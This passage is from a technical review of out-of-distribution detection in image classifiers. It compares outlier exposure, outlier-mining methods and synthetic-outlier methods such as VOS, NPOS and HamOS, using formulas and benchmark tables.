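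The GAN raised AUROC from 88.1% to 89.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 67.2% to 69.3% on CIFAR-100. Lee and colleagues had trained and tuned a separate network for each kind of test outlier, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues used the default settings and a single network for all of them. That is the right test for a user who does not know what outliers to expect, but it does not show the GAN's best performance. The comparison also relies on the generators of 2018, which could not reliably produce larger images or text, so it covers only the two CIFAR datasets.

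### What the trained network computes

The formula for the ideal output, which Bitterwolf and colleagues prove as their Theorem 2, follows from looking at one input $x$ at a time. Suppose $x$ turns up many times in training. In a share $p(\text{in}\mid x)$ of these cases it is a normal example, with a label drawn from $p(y\mid x,\text{in})$. In the rest it is an outlier, and its target is $1/K$ for every class. The average loss at $x$ is therefore

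$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[\,p(\text{in}\mid x)\,p(k\mid x,\text{in})+\tfrac{1}{K}\big(1-p(\text{in}\mid x)\big)\Big]\log p_k(x).$$

The terms in square brackets sum to one over the classes, so they form a probability distribution, and the whole expression is the cross-entropy between that distribution and the network's output. Cross-entropy is smallest when the two are equal, so the ideal output for class $k$ is the bracketed term for that class.

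The weight $\lambda$ on the outlier loss enters through $p(\text{in}\mid x)$. If training draws equally many normal examples and outliers, then

$$p(\text{in}\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid \text{in})}{p(x\mid \text{in})+\lambda\,p(x\mid \text{out})}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the value for images, an input that is equally common in both collections counts as normal with probability two thirds.

The detector then uses the highest class probability as its score, which works out as

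$$p(\text{in}\mid x)\Big[\max_y p(y\mid x,\text{in})-\tfrac{1}{K}\Big]+\tfrac{1}{K}.$$

This one number reflects both whether the input is familiar and how clear its class is. Suppose a network with ten classes is given two photographs. Photograph A almost certainly shows a familiar animal, but it is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. Photograph B is clearly a truck if it belongs to a known class, but it has a 40% chance of being an outlier.

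| | Photograph A | Photograph B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of being normal | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Probability of the likeliest class, if normal | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Score | 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.48 | 0.60 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.64 |

The detector therefore flags A before B, although B is eight times as likely to be an outlier.

The mixed score can also help when the test outliers are unlike the training outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network both to classify images and to separate normal images from outliers. At the threshold that keeps 95% of normal images, the separating output alone accepted 77.5% of the CIFAR-100 test outliers, and the mixed score accepted 58.7%. Averaged over seven test sets, the rates were 19.6% for the separating output and 16.1% for the mixed score. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, the separating output was slightly better on average, at 31.9% against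 33.1%.

The small probabilities in the same output put the two photographs in the right order. In an ideal network, every class that $x$ clearly does not belong to gets probability $(1-p(\text{in}\mid x))/K$, so the smaller these probabilities are, the more familiar the input is. They are 0.005 for A and 0.04 for B. Hendrycks and colleagues tried a score that uses all the class probabilities, the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution to the output, which is higher for more familiar inputs. It is 4.39 for A and 2.94 for B. This score beat the highest class probability on all four datasets they tried, cutting false alarms from 38.5% to 33.3% for CIFAR-100 and from 14.0% to 7.5% for Tiny ImageNet.

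A score computed from a classifier's output cannot recover information that the output lacks. Bitterwolf and colleagues imagine a classifier that sorts photographs of one-euro coins by issuing country. One side of the coin is the same in every country, so the correct output for a photograph of that side is a probability of $1/K$ for each of the $K$ countries. If the training outliers are poker chips, the correct output for a chip is the same. The ideal network therefore gives identical outputs for the common side of an ordinary coin and for a chip, whereas a classifier with a separate background class could easily tell them apart.

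### Choosing outliers from a large pool

Most images in a huge collection look nothing like the normal data. A partly trained network already classifies them as outliers, so training on them improves it little. From 2020 onwards, researchers developed several methods for selecting the more useful images, known as outlier mining.

*ATOM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses a classifier with a background class. Before each epoch, it scores 400,000 random candidate outliers by their probability of belonging to that class and sorts them from lowest to highest, so that those most like normal data come first. It then skips a fraction $q$ of the candidates, an eighth for CIFAR-10 and half for CIFAR-100, and trains on the next 100,000. It skips the top of the list because a pool such as 80 Million Tiny Images contains near-duplicates of CIFAR images, which collect there. ATOM also slightly alters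 half of the outliers in each batch, in the direction that makes them look most normal, to prepare the network for deliberate attacks.

For CIFAR-100, ATOM accepted 32.3% of unaltered test outliers, while the same training with randomly chosen outliers accepted 51.5%. The gap was small for CIFAR-10, at 1.7% against 2.7%. Without skipping ($q=0$), ATOM accepted 44.4% for CIFAR-100. For house numbers, which have no near-duplicates in the pool, $q=0$ was best.

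Ming, Fan and Li (2022), in *POEM*, objected that always picking the outliers that currently look hardest never tests whether the network's estimate of hardness is correct. Their method keeps a range of plausible boundaries between normal data and outliers. Each boundary is a vector of weights $w$ applied to the network's features $\phi(x)$, and a Bayesian linear regression determines how plausible each vector is. At the start of an epoch, POEM draws one $w$ at random according to its plausibility and scores 400,000 candidates by $-|w^\top\phi(x)|$, which is highest for images close to that boundary. It trains on the top 50,000 with the energy loss, then updates the regression with the new features. Because the boundary varies between draws, the method also explores regions that a single best guess would miss. For CIFAR-100, POEM accepted 15.1% of test outliers, compared with 19.3% for random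 selection with the same loss. Tripling the number of random outliers reduced the latter only to 19.2%. POEM took about twice as long to train as random selection.

Selecting outliers by difficulty can also produce too many images of one kind. Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *DOS*, sorted a pool into six groups of similar images and found that choosing the hardest outliers drew almost twice as many from one group as from another. To keep each batch varied, their method scales each candidate's feature vector to length one, so that vectors of large magnitude do not dominate, and groups the vectors into as many clusters as the batch needs outliers. It then takes the hardest image from each cluster, which is the one with the lowest background probability.

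Jiang and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-100 with two pools: a random sample of 300,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, and ImageNet-RC, a low-resolution version of ImageNet. The table shows the share of test outliers accepted.

| Selection of outliers | 300,000 Tiny Images | ImageNet-RC |
|---|---|---|
| Random, uniform-label loss | 47.1% | 10.0% |
| Random, background class | 39.9% | 7.6% |
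| Hardest first (ATOM without the altered images) | 50.2% | 8.0% |
| POEM | 55.7% | 6.9% |
| DOS | 24.4% | 3.2% |

DOS does best in both columns, but the choice of pool matters more than the selection method. Moving from the small sample to ImageNet-RC took plain outlier exposure from 47.1% to 10.0%, a bigger improvement than any selection method achieved within one pool. On the small sample, two of the three mining methods did worse than random selection. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the sample's size, though leftover near-duplicates may also have contributed.

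Later results for mining are weaker. In *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 classifier with Tiny ImageNet as the outliers. POEM accepted 17.8% of test outliers, about the same as random selection with the same energy loss (18.2%) and worse than plain outlier exposure (13.8%). On ImageNet-1K, with a cleaned-up version of ImageNet-21K as the outlier pool, POEM accepted 67.8% and plain exposure 61.9%.

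Those two pools are typical of current practice, and much recent work changes the outliers or the loss. MixOE blends outliers with training images, and DivOE perturbs them to make them more varied. Shen and colleagues' method, RecOE, fits one low-dimensional subspace to the features of normal images and another to the features of outliers, then scores an input by which subspace reproduces it better. It accepted 4.4% of test outliers on CIFAR-10 and 36.3% on ImageNet-1K. Bitterwolf and colleagues had found little difference between losses, but they compared only losses that act on the network's outputs, while RecOE's loss reshapes the network's features.

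On ImageNet-1K, plain exposure also did worse than a recent version of the Mahalanobis distance, which uses no outliers for training. Exposure accepted 61.9% of the test outliers, while the distance score accepted 49.5%. The two used different network weights, and the classifier behind the distance score was less accurate (68.7% against 75.9%). For a large and varied set of classes, a big collection of real outliers therefore does not guarantee a better detector.

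### What the collection has to provide

The method assumes that a suitable collection exists and that people may use it. 80 Million Tiny Images shows that this can change. Researchers at MIT and New York University built it in 2006 by copying more than 53,000 nouns from WordNet, a dictionary database, and automatically downloading pictures for each from search engines. In 2020, research by Abeba Birhane, a doctoral student in Dublin, exposed slurs among its labels (Science Foundation Ireland, *Lero researcher finds racist and misogynistic terms in image library*, 2020). Nearly 2,000 images were labelled with the same racist slur, according to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*, and the collection also contained pornographic pictures taken without consent.

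The creators apologised, took the collection offline permanently and asked researchers to delete their copies. They explained in a statement quoted by The Next Web (2020) that the images were too numerous and too small for people to check reliably by eye. The dataset was attractive for outlier exposure because it was large and collected automatically, but these same properties made it impossible to clean. Jiang and colleagues still used a sample of 300,000 of its images in 2023.

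Bitterwolf and colleagues replaced the withdrawn collection with OpenImages, which has about nine million photographs, and outlier exposure still reduced the average share of accepted outliers from 53.0% to 15.2% for CIFAR-10 and from 67.6% to 35.0% for CIFAR-100.

The collection should also be free of normal data. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the supposed outliers are really normal images, and the two losses have equal weight. For a typical normal image that resembles none of the genuine outliers, the formula for $p(\text{in}\mid x)$ then gives $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ instead of 1. At a contamination of 1% this is 0.99, which hardly matters. But mining selects the supposed outliers that look most normal, so it concentrates the contamination. If normal images make up half of the selected images, the value drops to 0.67, and with ten classes the network's ideal confidence in an obvious cat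 falls to 0.70. ATOM avoids this by skipping the top of its list.

Finally, the collection has to prepare the network for any outlier it may receive. When an input resembles neither the normal data nor anything in the collection, both densities in the formula are practically zero, and their ratio is uninformative. Uniform noise avoids this gap in principle because it covers the whole input space, however thinly. A network exposed to photographs instead has to extrapolate to such inputs, and even nine million photographs may not help with outliers that resemble the training classes. After exposure to OpenImages, the CIFAR-100 classifier accepted 84.6% of CIFAR-10 images as normal, compared with 80.6% for the plain classifier.

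## The case for sampling outliers from Gaussians fitted to the network's features

Du and colleagues' method, Virtual Outlier Synthesis (VOS), fits a Gaussian distribution to each known class in the network's feature space and uses low-probability samples from it as virtual outliers. This avoids the need to collect outliers from outside.

### How VOS works

VOS was built for object detectors, which compute a feature vector $z$ for each object in a bounding box, but it works the same way in a classifier that computes one $z$ per image. Each training step goes as follows.

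1. Every class has a queue of its 1,000 most recent feature vectors (300 for driving scenes, where some classes are rare). New vectors push out the oldest.
2. From the $N$ stored vectors, $N_k$ of them in class $k$, the program computes a mean for each class and one covariance matrix for all classes together:

$$\hat\mu_k=\frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k} z_i,\qquad \hat\Sigma=\frac{1}{N}\sum_k\sum_{i:\,y_i=k}(z_i-\hat\mu_k)(z_i-\hat\mu_k)^\top$$

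3. For each class it draws 10,000 points from the Gaussian with mean $\hat\mu_k$ and covariance $\hat\Sigma$, and keeps only the least likely one. This is also the draw with the greatest Mahalanobis distance from the class mean.
4. The network's last layer, which is linear, turns this virtual outlier $v$ into logits, and the logits give an energy $E(v)$. In object detectors the energy has a learned weight for each class, because some classes are much more common than others.
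5. The energies of virtual outliers and real features go through a small extra network $\phi$ to a logistic loss.

With $x$ for a real training example, the loss in the last step is

$$\mathbb{E}_{v}\big[\log\big(1+e^{-\phi(E(v))}\big)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log\big(1+e^{\phi(E(x))}\big)\big].$$

Here a high $\phi$ indicates an outlier. A virtual outlier with $\phi=2$ adds 0.13 to the loss, and one with $\phi=-2$ adds 2.13. At test time, the probability that an input is normal is $1/(1+e^{\phi(E(x))})$, which is 0.12 for $\phi=2$ and 0.88 for $\phi=-2$.

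Other accounts of VOS use the opposite sign. Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, write the loss so that a high $\phi$ means "normal", and the public pytorch-ood implementation (*Source code for pytorch_ood.loss.vos*) labels normal data 1 and outliers 0. Since training determines $\phi$, the choice of sign makes no difference as long as the test-time formula matches. The VOS paper does contain one mistake. The simpler, error-counting loss printed before the logistic loss penalises outliers for having positive energy, which they should have according to the text.

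The outlier loss is added to the ordinary training loss with a weight of 0.1. It starts late, after 12,000 of 18,000 iterations in the main experiment, because the Gaussians are of little use until the network has learned to separate the classes.

### Why work in feature space

One reason to sample outliers in feature space is that a feature vector is much smaller than an image. Du and colleagues compared VOS with a GAN that produced colour images of 100 by 100 pixels, or 30,000 numbers each, whereas a feature vector in the same detector has 1,024. Drawing from a Gaussian also avoids the need to train a second network, and such training can be unstable.

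Nobody has to collect outside data either, or check it for images of the known classes. Because the queues keep refilling, the virtual outliers stay around the known classes as the features change during training. The features of a photograph from an outside dataset also change, but nothing keeps them close to those classes.

Virtual outliers also suit object detection because each one represents a single object. A street scene usually contains both known and unknown objects, so an image that is an outlier as a whole fits the task badly.

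### The results of 2022

The main experiment used PASCAL-VOC, a set of photographs with 20 labelled classes such as person, bicycle and dining table. The test outliers were 930 images from COCO, a larger collection of everyday photographs, and 1,761 from OpenImages. A second detector was trained on driving scenes. The table compares VOS with the energy score of the same kind of network trained without outliers. FPR95 is the share of outliers accepted.

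| Normal data and test outliers | FPR95, energy score | FPR95, VOS | AUROC, energy score | AUROC, VOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-VOC, COCO | 56.89% | 47.53% | 83.69% | 88.70% |
| PASCAL-VOC, OpenImages | 58.69% | 51.33% | 82.98% | 85.23% |
| Driving scenes, COCO | 60.06% | 44.27% | 77.48% | 86.87% |
| Driving scenes, OpenImages | 54.97% | 35.54% | 79.60% | 88.52% |
| CIFAR-10, six test sets (WideResNet) | 33.01% | 24.87% | 91.88% | 94.06% |
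| CIFAR-10, six test sets (DenseNet) | 27.44% | 22.47% | 94.51% | 95.33% |

The method barely reduces performance on the original task. CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 94.84% to 94.68%, and the PASCAL-VOC detector found and named known objects as well as before. The method sometimes beats the best alternative by only a small margin. On CIFAR-10 with DenseNet, for example, a score based on correlations between features accepted 23.13% of outliers without any retraining.

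Du and colleagues also trained the PASCAL-VOC detector by outlier exposure, with real photographs from OpenImages, and it reached an AUROC of 90.18% on COCO, compared with 83.69% for the energy score. VOS achieved about three quarters of that improvement and used no real outliers.

The detection figures need correcting because some of the outlier images contain training classes. Du and colleagues had inspected the images by hand to exclude these classes, but three years later *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) found people and dining tables in them. The benchmark counts it as a mistake when a detector correctly reports a person in one of these images.

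The result also leaves out images on which the detector drew no box that could be scored, which were 35.81% of the COCO images with the plain PASCAL-VOC detector and 32.58% with the VOS detector. All the methods were tested on the same images, so VOS may well keep its lead on a cleaner test, but the exact figures are less reliable than the CIFAR-10 ones.

### What the choice of outliers contributed

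Du and colleagues then swapped the virtual outliers for other kinds and retrained the PASCAL-VOC detector each time. (The paper is unclear about whether the two kinds of synthetic image used the same loss as the rest.) These are the AUROCs with COCO as the test outliers:

| Training outliers | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None (energy score) | 83.69% |
| VOS | 88.70% |
| Plain Gaussian noise as feature vectors | 85.98% |
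| Images from a GAN | 83.67% |
| Image regions that the detector considers clear background | 77.26% |
| Real features plus Gaussian noise | 68.02% |
| Real features plus noise trained to move them away | 66.67% |
| Blends of two training objects | 61.23% to 63.99% |

Plain Gaussian noise, which ignores the classes, gains 2.3 points, compared with 5.0 for VOS. Nearly half of the benefit of VOS therefore comes from having some outliers in feature space, and the other 2.7 points come from fitting them to the classes. That difference is about twice the standard deviation of the VOS result over three runs (1.2 points), and the paper reports no standard deviation for noise. Fitting the Gaussians probably helps, but this one comparison is modest evidence for it.

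Badly placed outliers hurt performance far more than well-placed ones help. Adding Gaussian noise to real features made results almost 16 points worse than using no outliers. Du and colleagues attribute the failure of the background regions to their closeness to normal data, and the same explanation fits here. Slightly disturbed copies of normal features give an outlier density $h_2$ that is high wherever the normal density $h_1$ is high, so the likelihood ratio $h_1/h_2$ from the case for uniform noise is nearly flat and the classifier has little to learn from it. VOS discards 9,999 of every 10,000 draws, so very few of its outliers land in the middle of a class.

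The number of draws kept also seems to matter. In tuning tests with speckled copies of PASCAL-VOC images as the outliers, keeping the ten least likely draws per class instead of one lowered AUROC from 83.41% to 74.33%. But FPR95 fell from 69.72% with four draws to 57.57% with five, then rose to 76.25% with ten, so single runs of this test are noisy.

The loss mattered about as much as the source of the outliers. When the virtual outliers were treated as an extra background class, AUROC on COCO was 85.26%, slightly below that of plain noise with the logistic loss, and FPR95 rose from 47.53% to 65.25%. Bitterwolf and colleagues found much smaller differences between losses, but they used real outliers and whole images.

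### Why a Gaussian is a reasonable first guess

The argument for Gaussian features predates VOS. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, start from a standard result in statistics. Suppose the features of each class follow a Gaussian with its own mean $\mu_k$ and a shared covariance $\Sigma$, and class $k$ makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the data. By Bayes' rule,

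$$p(k\mid z)\;\propto\;\pi_k\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12(z-\mu_k)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_k)\Big).$$

Multiplying out the square gives three terms. One of them, $-\tfrac12 z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z$, is the same for every class and cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one. What remains is a softmax over the logits

$$f_k(z)=\mu_k^\top\Sigma^{-1}z-\tfrac12\mu_k^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_k+\log\pi_k,$$

which are linear in $z$. This is exactly the form of a network's last layer, so for Gaussian classes of the same shape a softmax classifier with the right weights makes the fewest possible errors.

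The converse does not hold. If we multiply every class density by the same function of $z$ and rescale, that function cancels too, so a softmax classifier is still optimal even though the classes are no longer Gaussian. Lee and colleagues are careful to write only that the features "might" be Gaussian.

The experiments supported the Gaussian assumption. Assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean, in Mahalanobis distance, was about as accurate as using the softmax classifier. The distance was also useful for detecting outliers. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, house numbers as the outliers, and a threshold that kept 95% of normal images, the maximum softmax probability detected 32.47% of the outliers and the plain distance detected 54.51%. The often-quoted figure of 96.42% also required a small adjustment to each test image and a weighted sum of distances from several layers,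 so the Gaussian alone does not account for it.

The term that cancels also explains why a classifier with Gaussian features may still need outliers in training. Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, point out that the energy of the linear logits lacks this term and so need not follow the density of the data. In their example, two equally common classes lie on a line, with means at −2 and 2 and variance 1. Up to a constant, the logits are $-2z-2$ and $2z-2$. The energy is about −2 at the right-hand mean, $z=2$, and about −10 at $z=6$. Lower energy is taken to mean more familiar, so $z=6$ counts as much more familiar than $z=2$, although normal data are about 3,000 times rarer there. Without outliers, nothing in the training objective corrects this. Even with outliers, the architecture determines whether a linear last layer can correct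 it.

Morteza and Li propose computing the energy from the Mahalanobis distances instead, which restores the missing term. On CIFAR-100, this lowered the share of accepted outliers from 73.60% to 57.03%, but on CIFAR-10 it raised the share from 33.01% to 37.21%. The CIFAR-10 result suggests that real features are only roughly Gaussian, since the new score would be optimal if they were exactly Gaussian.

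On the PASCAL-VOC detector trained without outliers, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 59.25% with COCO as the outliers, not far above chance, though it reached 84.92% on the driving scenes. If unknown objects reliably fell in the tails of the fitted Gaussians, the AUROC on PASCAL-VOC should have been much higher. VOS still improved detection there, so that improvement is poor evidence for the Gaussian assumption that motivated the method.

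### Replacing the Gaussian with a distribution on a sphere

The Mahalanobis distance is still among the best scores for some networks but fails on others. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compared two strong ImageNet classifiers on the hand-picked outliers of NINCO. Using the distance, 31.3% of the outliers were wrongly accepted with one classifier and 58.2% with the other, more accurate one. The second network's feature vectors varied in length far more than a Gaussian with a shared covariance allows. Scaling every vector to length one before measuring the distance consistently improved detection across 44 networks.

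Vectors of length one lie on the surface of a sphere, where the von Mises–Fisher distribution is the natural counterpart of a round Gaussian. For class $k$, its density at a vector $z$ is proportional to $e^{\kappa\,\mu_k^\top z}$, where $\mu_k$ is the central direction of the class and $\kappa$ measures how tightly the class clusters around it. *VMF-GOS* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) samples virtual outliers from the edge of this distribution, a step called Geometry-guided virtual Outlier Synthesis (GOS).

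They use the fact that when $\kappa$ is large, the quantity $\xi=2\kappa(1-\mu_k^\top z)$ approximately follows a chi-square distribution with $d-1$ degrees of freedom, where $d$ is the number of features. Its mean is $d-1$ and its standard deviation $\sqrt{2(d-1)}$. GOS picks $\xi$ at random between two and three standard deviations above the mean, converts it to a cosine $t=1-\xi/(2\kappa)$, and takes a random unit vector $v_\perp$ at right angles to $\mu_k$. The virtual outlier is

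$$z=t\,\mu_k+\sqrt{1-t^2}\;v_\perp.$$

With 129 features and $\kappa=1000$, $\xi$ has a mean of 128 and a standard deviation of 16. A typical member of the class lies about 21 degrees from the central direction, and the outliers lie between 23 and 24 degrees from it. VOS draws 10,000 points and discards nearly all of them, whereas GOS places each outlier directly in the intended region. Unlike VOS, GOS also gives each class its own spread, but it assumes that the spread is the same in every direction, an assumption VOS does not need.

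Peng and colleagues tested the method on versions of CIFAR in which the most common class has 100 times as many training images as the rarest. On CIFAR-10 its average AUROC was 91.65%, against 89.77% for outlier exposure with real images and 92.87% for EAT, a later method that also trains on real outliers. On CIFAR-100 it had the best average, but the results varied widely between test sets:

| Test outliers (AUROC, uneven CIFAR-100) | Outlier exposure | EAT | GOS |
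|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 77.6% | 83.1% | 98.4% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 77.1% | 81.1% | 89.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 68.0% | 68.3% | 71.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 62.2% | 61.6% | 63.7% |
| Textures | 76.7% | 80.3% | 71.1% |
| Places365 | 75.8% | 78.3% | 67.9% |
| Average | 72.9% | 75.5% | 77.1% |

House numbers account for the lead over EAT. On the other five test sets, EAT averages 73.9% and GOS 72.8%.

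These results are also hard to attribute to the sphere, because Peng and colleagues did not run VOS or any other Gaussian version for comparison. Their full method also includes a correction for the uneven classes, a loss that pulls features towards their own class and away from the virtual outliers, and an energy loss modelled on that of VOS. The energy loss, added last, raised AUROC by only 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 on CIFAR-100.

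The test-time score mattered more. The 77.1% on CIFAR-100 depends on ODIN, a procedure that slightly changes each test image to raise the network's confidence before scoring it. With the plain energy score, the full method had an AUROC of 70.29%, slightly below the 71.53% of a network trained without any of its components.

### What has to be true of the features

VOS assumes that each class forms a single cluster. Suppose a class has two, centred at −3 and 3 on one feature, each with a standard deviation of 1. The fitted Gaussian has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 3.2. The least likely of 10,000 draws from it typically lies above 12 or below −12. The Gaussian's density is highest at 0, in the empty gap between the clusters, so there are no virtual outliers near an unfamiliar object whose features fall in that gap.

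The method also assumes that all classes have the same shape. If two equally large classes have standard deviations of 1 and 3, their shared standard deviation is about 2.2, and the virtual outliers lie about 9 from each mean. That is nine standard deviations out for the tighter class, which is probably too far to be of much use. It is only three for the looser class, and about 0.3% of that class's real members lie farther out. GOS relaxes this assumption, but only for the overall spread of a class.

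With 1,024 features, the covariance matrix has 524,800 distinct entries, which VOS estimates from 20,000 stored vectors on PASCAL-VOC. Pooling all the classes makes this feasible, which is a good practical reason to assume that they share a covariance even if that is implausible. pytorch-ood also adds 0.0001 to each diagonal entry, which keeps the matrix invertible when there is little data. Rare classes remain a problem because their means are uncertain too. In the uneven version of CIFAR-100, the rarest class has five training images, so a queue of 1,000 vectors would hold about 200 versions of each image.

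Finally, unknown inputs have to land in the tails of the known classes, or at least on the same side of the learned boundary as the virtual outliers. Karzanov and Detyniecki doubt that a simple distribution can capture real anomalies, which often have a structure of their own. Fitting the known classes more closely would not resolve this, because the fit doesn't show where the network maps unknown inputs. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the features of dogs landed among those of cats, where VOS is designed not to place outliers.

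## The case for outliers that follow the geometry of the learned features

VOS reduces each class to a mean and a shared covariance matrix, which discards everything else about how the features are arranged. Several newer methods keep the stored features and use them to decide where to place outliers. *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* (Tao, Du and colleagues, 2023) calls the Gaussian model "a strong and restrictive assumption", and two of its four authors had also developed VOS.

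Karzanov and Detyniecki extend this criticism from normal data to outliers. They write that real anomalies "can exhibit structured or domain-specific characteristics", which samples from a simple distribution may not capture.

The two references cited for this broader claim about real anomalies give it little support. *Detecting Outliers in Non-IID Data*, a review by Siddiqi, Qureshi and colleagues (2023), covers data that drift over time or depend on one another, such as sensor streams and social networks. It describes a "concentration assumption", under which normal points cluster more densely than outliers. Steinwart and colleagues used a similar assumption to justify uniform noise, so it hardly counts against simple priors. The other reference is to Tao and colleagues, whose objection concerns the shape of the normal features. The claim may well be right, but it needs experimental support.

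### NPOS: sampling around the rarest features

Tao and colleagues' method, NPOS, finds the normal features with the fewest close neighbours and scatters outliers around them.

1. The program stores recent feature vectors for each class and scales them to length one.
2. For each stored vector $z$ it measures the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour, $d_k(z)=\|z-z_{(k)}\|$. The vectors with the largest distances become the boundary points.
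3. Around each boundary point $z_i$ it draws several candidates from a round Gaussian, $v\sim\mathcal N(z_i,\sigma^2 I)$.
4. It keeps the candidate with the largest $d_k$ and rejects the others, which are more likely to lie among normal data.
5. A small extra network learns to tell the surviving outliers from normal features, using a logistic loss like that of VOS.

The theory behind these steps is closer to the case for uniform noise than the criticism of simple priors suggests. Let $\hat p$ be the estimated density of normal features and $\beta$ a threshold. The ideal outlier distribution in NPOS is

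$$q(z)\;\propto\;\begin{cases}\hat p(z) & \text{if } \hat p(z)\le\beta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This is the tail of the normal data. Separating it from the rest means finding the density level set at $\beta$, which is also possible with uniform noise in feature space. NPOS finds the level set more efficiently because few of its samples land far from the boundary, but its account of what an outlier is remains the same.

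In principle, the method can also follow shapes that a Gaussian misses. The class in the discussion of VOS has two clusters, centred at −3 and 3. With a small $k$, the points on the inner edges of the clusters have distant $k$th neighbours, so some outliers land in the gap. A large $k$ can prevent this. For CIFAR, Tao and colleagues store 600 vectors per class and set $k=300$. If the neighbours come from the same class, the 300th neighbour is about 3 away for a point on an inner edge and about 5 away for a point on an outer edge. NPOS would then choose the outer edges and leave the gap empty, much as VOS does.

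### What NPOS gained

The main experiment used 100 ImageNet classes and CLIP, a network pretrained to match images with their descriptions. Tao and colleagues fine-tuned its last layers and tested it on photographs of plants (iNaturalist), scenes (SUN and Places) and textures. On average, NPOS accepted 5.76% of the outliers and VOS accepted 19.16%.

NPOS also uses a different classification loss, which pulls each feature vector towards a central direction for its class. Tao and colleagues separated the effects of the two changes by giving VOS the same loss and giving NPOS ordinary cross-entropy. The table shows the share of outliers accepted.

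| Classification loss | Gaussian outliers | NPOS outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 19.16% | 17.94% |
| Loss that tightens the classes | 15.08% | 5.76% |

The geometric outliers have a large advantage in the lower row, where only the source of the outliers differs, and almost none in the upper row. The upper comparison is less controlled, because VOS kept its own outlier loss and test-time score. A plain fine-tuned network that scored images by nearest-neighbour distance, without any training outliers, accepted 17.91%. So NPOS seems to need tightly clustered classes before its outliers help, which is awkward for a method promoted for making no assumption about the features.

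On the full ImageNet-1K the advantage shrinks and depends on the kind of outlier:

| Outliers accepted (ImageNet-1K) | Gaussian outliers, same loss | NPOS |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 28.99% | 16.58% |
| SUN | 36.88% | 43.77% |
| Places | 38.39% | 45.27% |
| Textures | 61.02% | 46.12% |
| Average | 41.32% | 37.93% |

The average AUROCs are practically equal, at 91.19% for the Gaussian outliers and 91.22% for NPOS.

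Tao and colleagues also trained networks from scratch. On CIFAR-10, NPOS accepted 10.16% of outliers and VOS accepted 27.88%. On CIFAR-100, the rates were 40.77% and 68.18%. NPOS also used a different loss in these comparisons, and its networks trained for 500 epochs, while the plain classifiers behind several other baselines trained for only 100.

In the CIFAR-100 results, VOS accepts only 29.95% of Places365 images but 75.61% of LSUN scenes, and the plain energy score shows the same pattern. These figures look wrong because both methods showed the opposite pattern on CIFAR-10. The Places365 and LSUN columns may have been swapped for the older methods. A swap would not affect the averages, and NPOS does worse than VOS on Places365 either way, at 80.41%.

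### HamOS: chains that start between classes

In *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Li and Zhang (2025) object that NPOS outliers bunch up around the boundary points and lack variety. Their method, HamOS, produces outliers in chains, each outlier starting from the previous one.

An added layer first maps the features onto a sphere of radius one, with 128 dimensions for CIFAR. Each class is paired with its four nearest neighbours, and a chain starts at the midpoint between the two class centres, projected back onto the sphere. For a pair of classes $u$ and $v$, Li and Zhang define the "OOD-ness" of a point as

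$$P(z)=\tfrac12\big(d_k(z;u)+d_k(z;v)\big),$$

where $d_k(z;u)$ is the distance to the $k$-th nearest stored feature of class $u$. A point at distances 0.8 and 1.0 has an OOD-ness of 0.9. The sampler treats it as 1.5 times as probable as a midpoint that lies 0.6 from both classes.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws samples from such a density by simulating a puck sliding on an uneven surface. The height of the surface is $U(z)=-\log P(z)$, so it slopes down towards higher OOD-ness. The program gives the puck a random push $q$, follows it for three short steps, and compares the total energy $H=U(z)+\tfrac12\|q\|^2$ before and after. It accepts the new position with probability $\min(1, e^{H_{\text{before}}-H_{\text{after}}})$. Each chain makes five pushes, each from the last accepted position, and gives up to five outliers.

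A further check keeps the chains out of the known classes by rejecting any position where the highest estimated class probability is more than about 10% above its value at the starting midpoint.

The accepted outliers then go into a loss meant to make them a poor match for every class. The printed formula has the opposite sign from the uniform-label loss of Hendrycks and colleagues and would reward confidently assigning outliers to a class. This is presumably a misprint, since it contradicts the stated aim.

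All the methods in the next table started from the same pretrained networks and were fine-tuned for 20 epochs. CIDER, the tightening loss that HamOS uses by default, was run here without outliers. Each cell gives the average share of far-OOD images accepted.

| Normal data | VOS | NPOS | CIDER, no outliers | HamOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 42.37% | 14.39% | 16.28% | 10.48% |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.55% | 51.41% | 49.64% | 46.68% |
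| ImageNet-1K | 45.96% | 50.41% | 46.31% | 44.59% |

HamOS is best in every row. The paper's claimed 27.17% improvement on CIFAR-10 is a relative improvement over NPOS, equal to 3.9 percentage points. The VOS figure for CIFAR-10 is unreliable because its standard deviation over repeated runs is 21 points.

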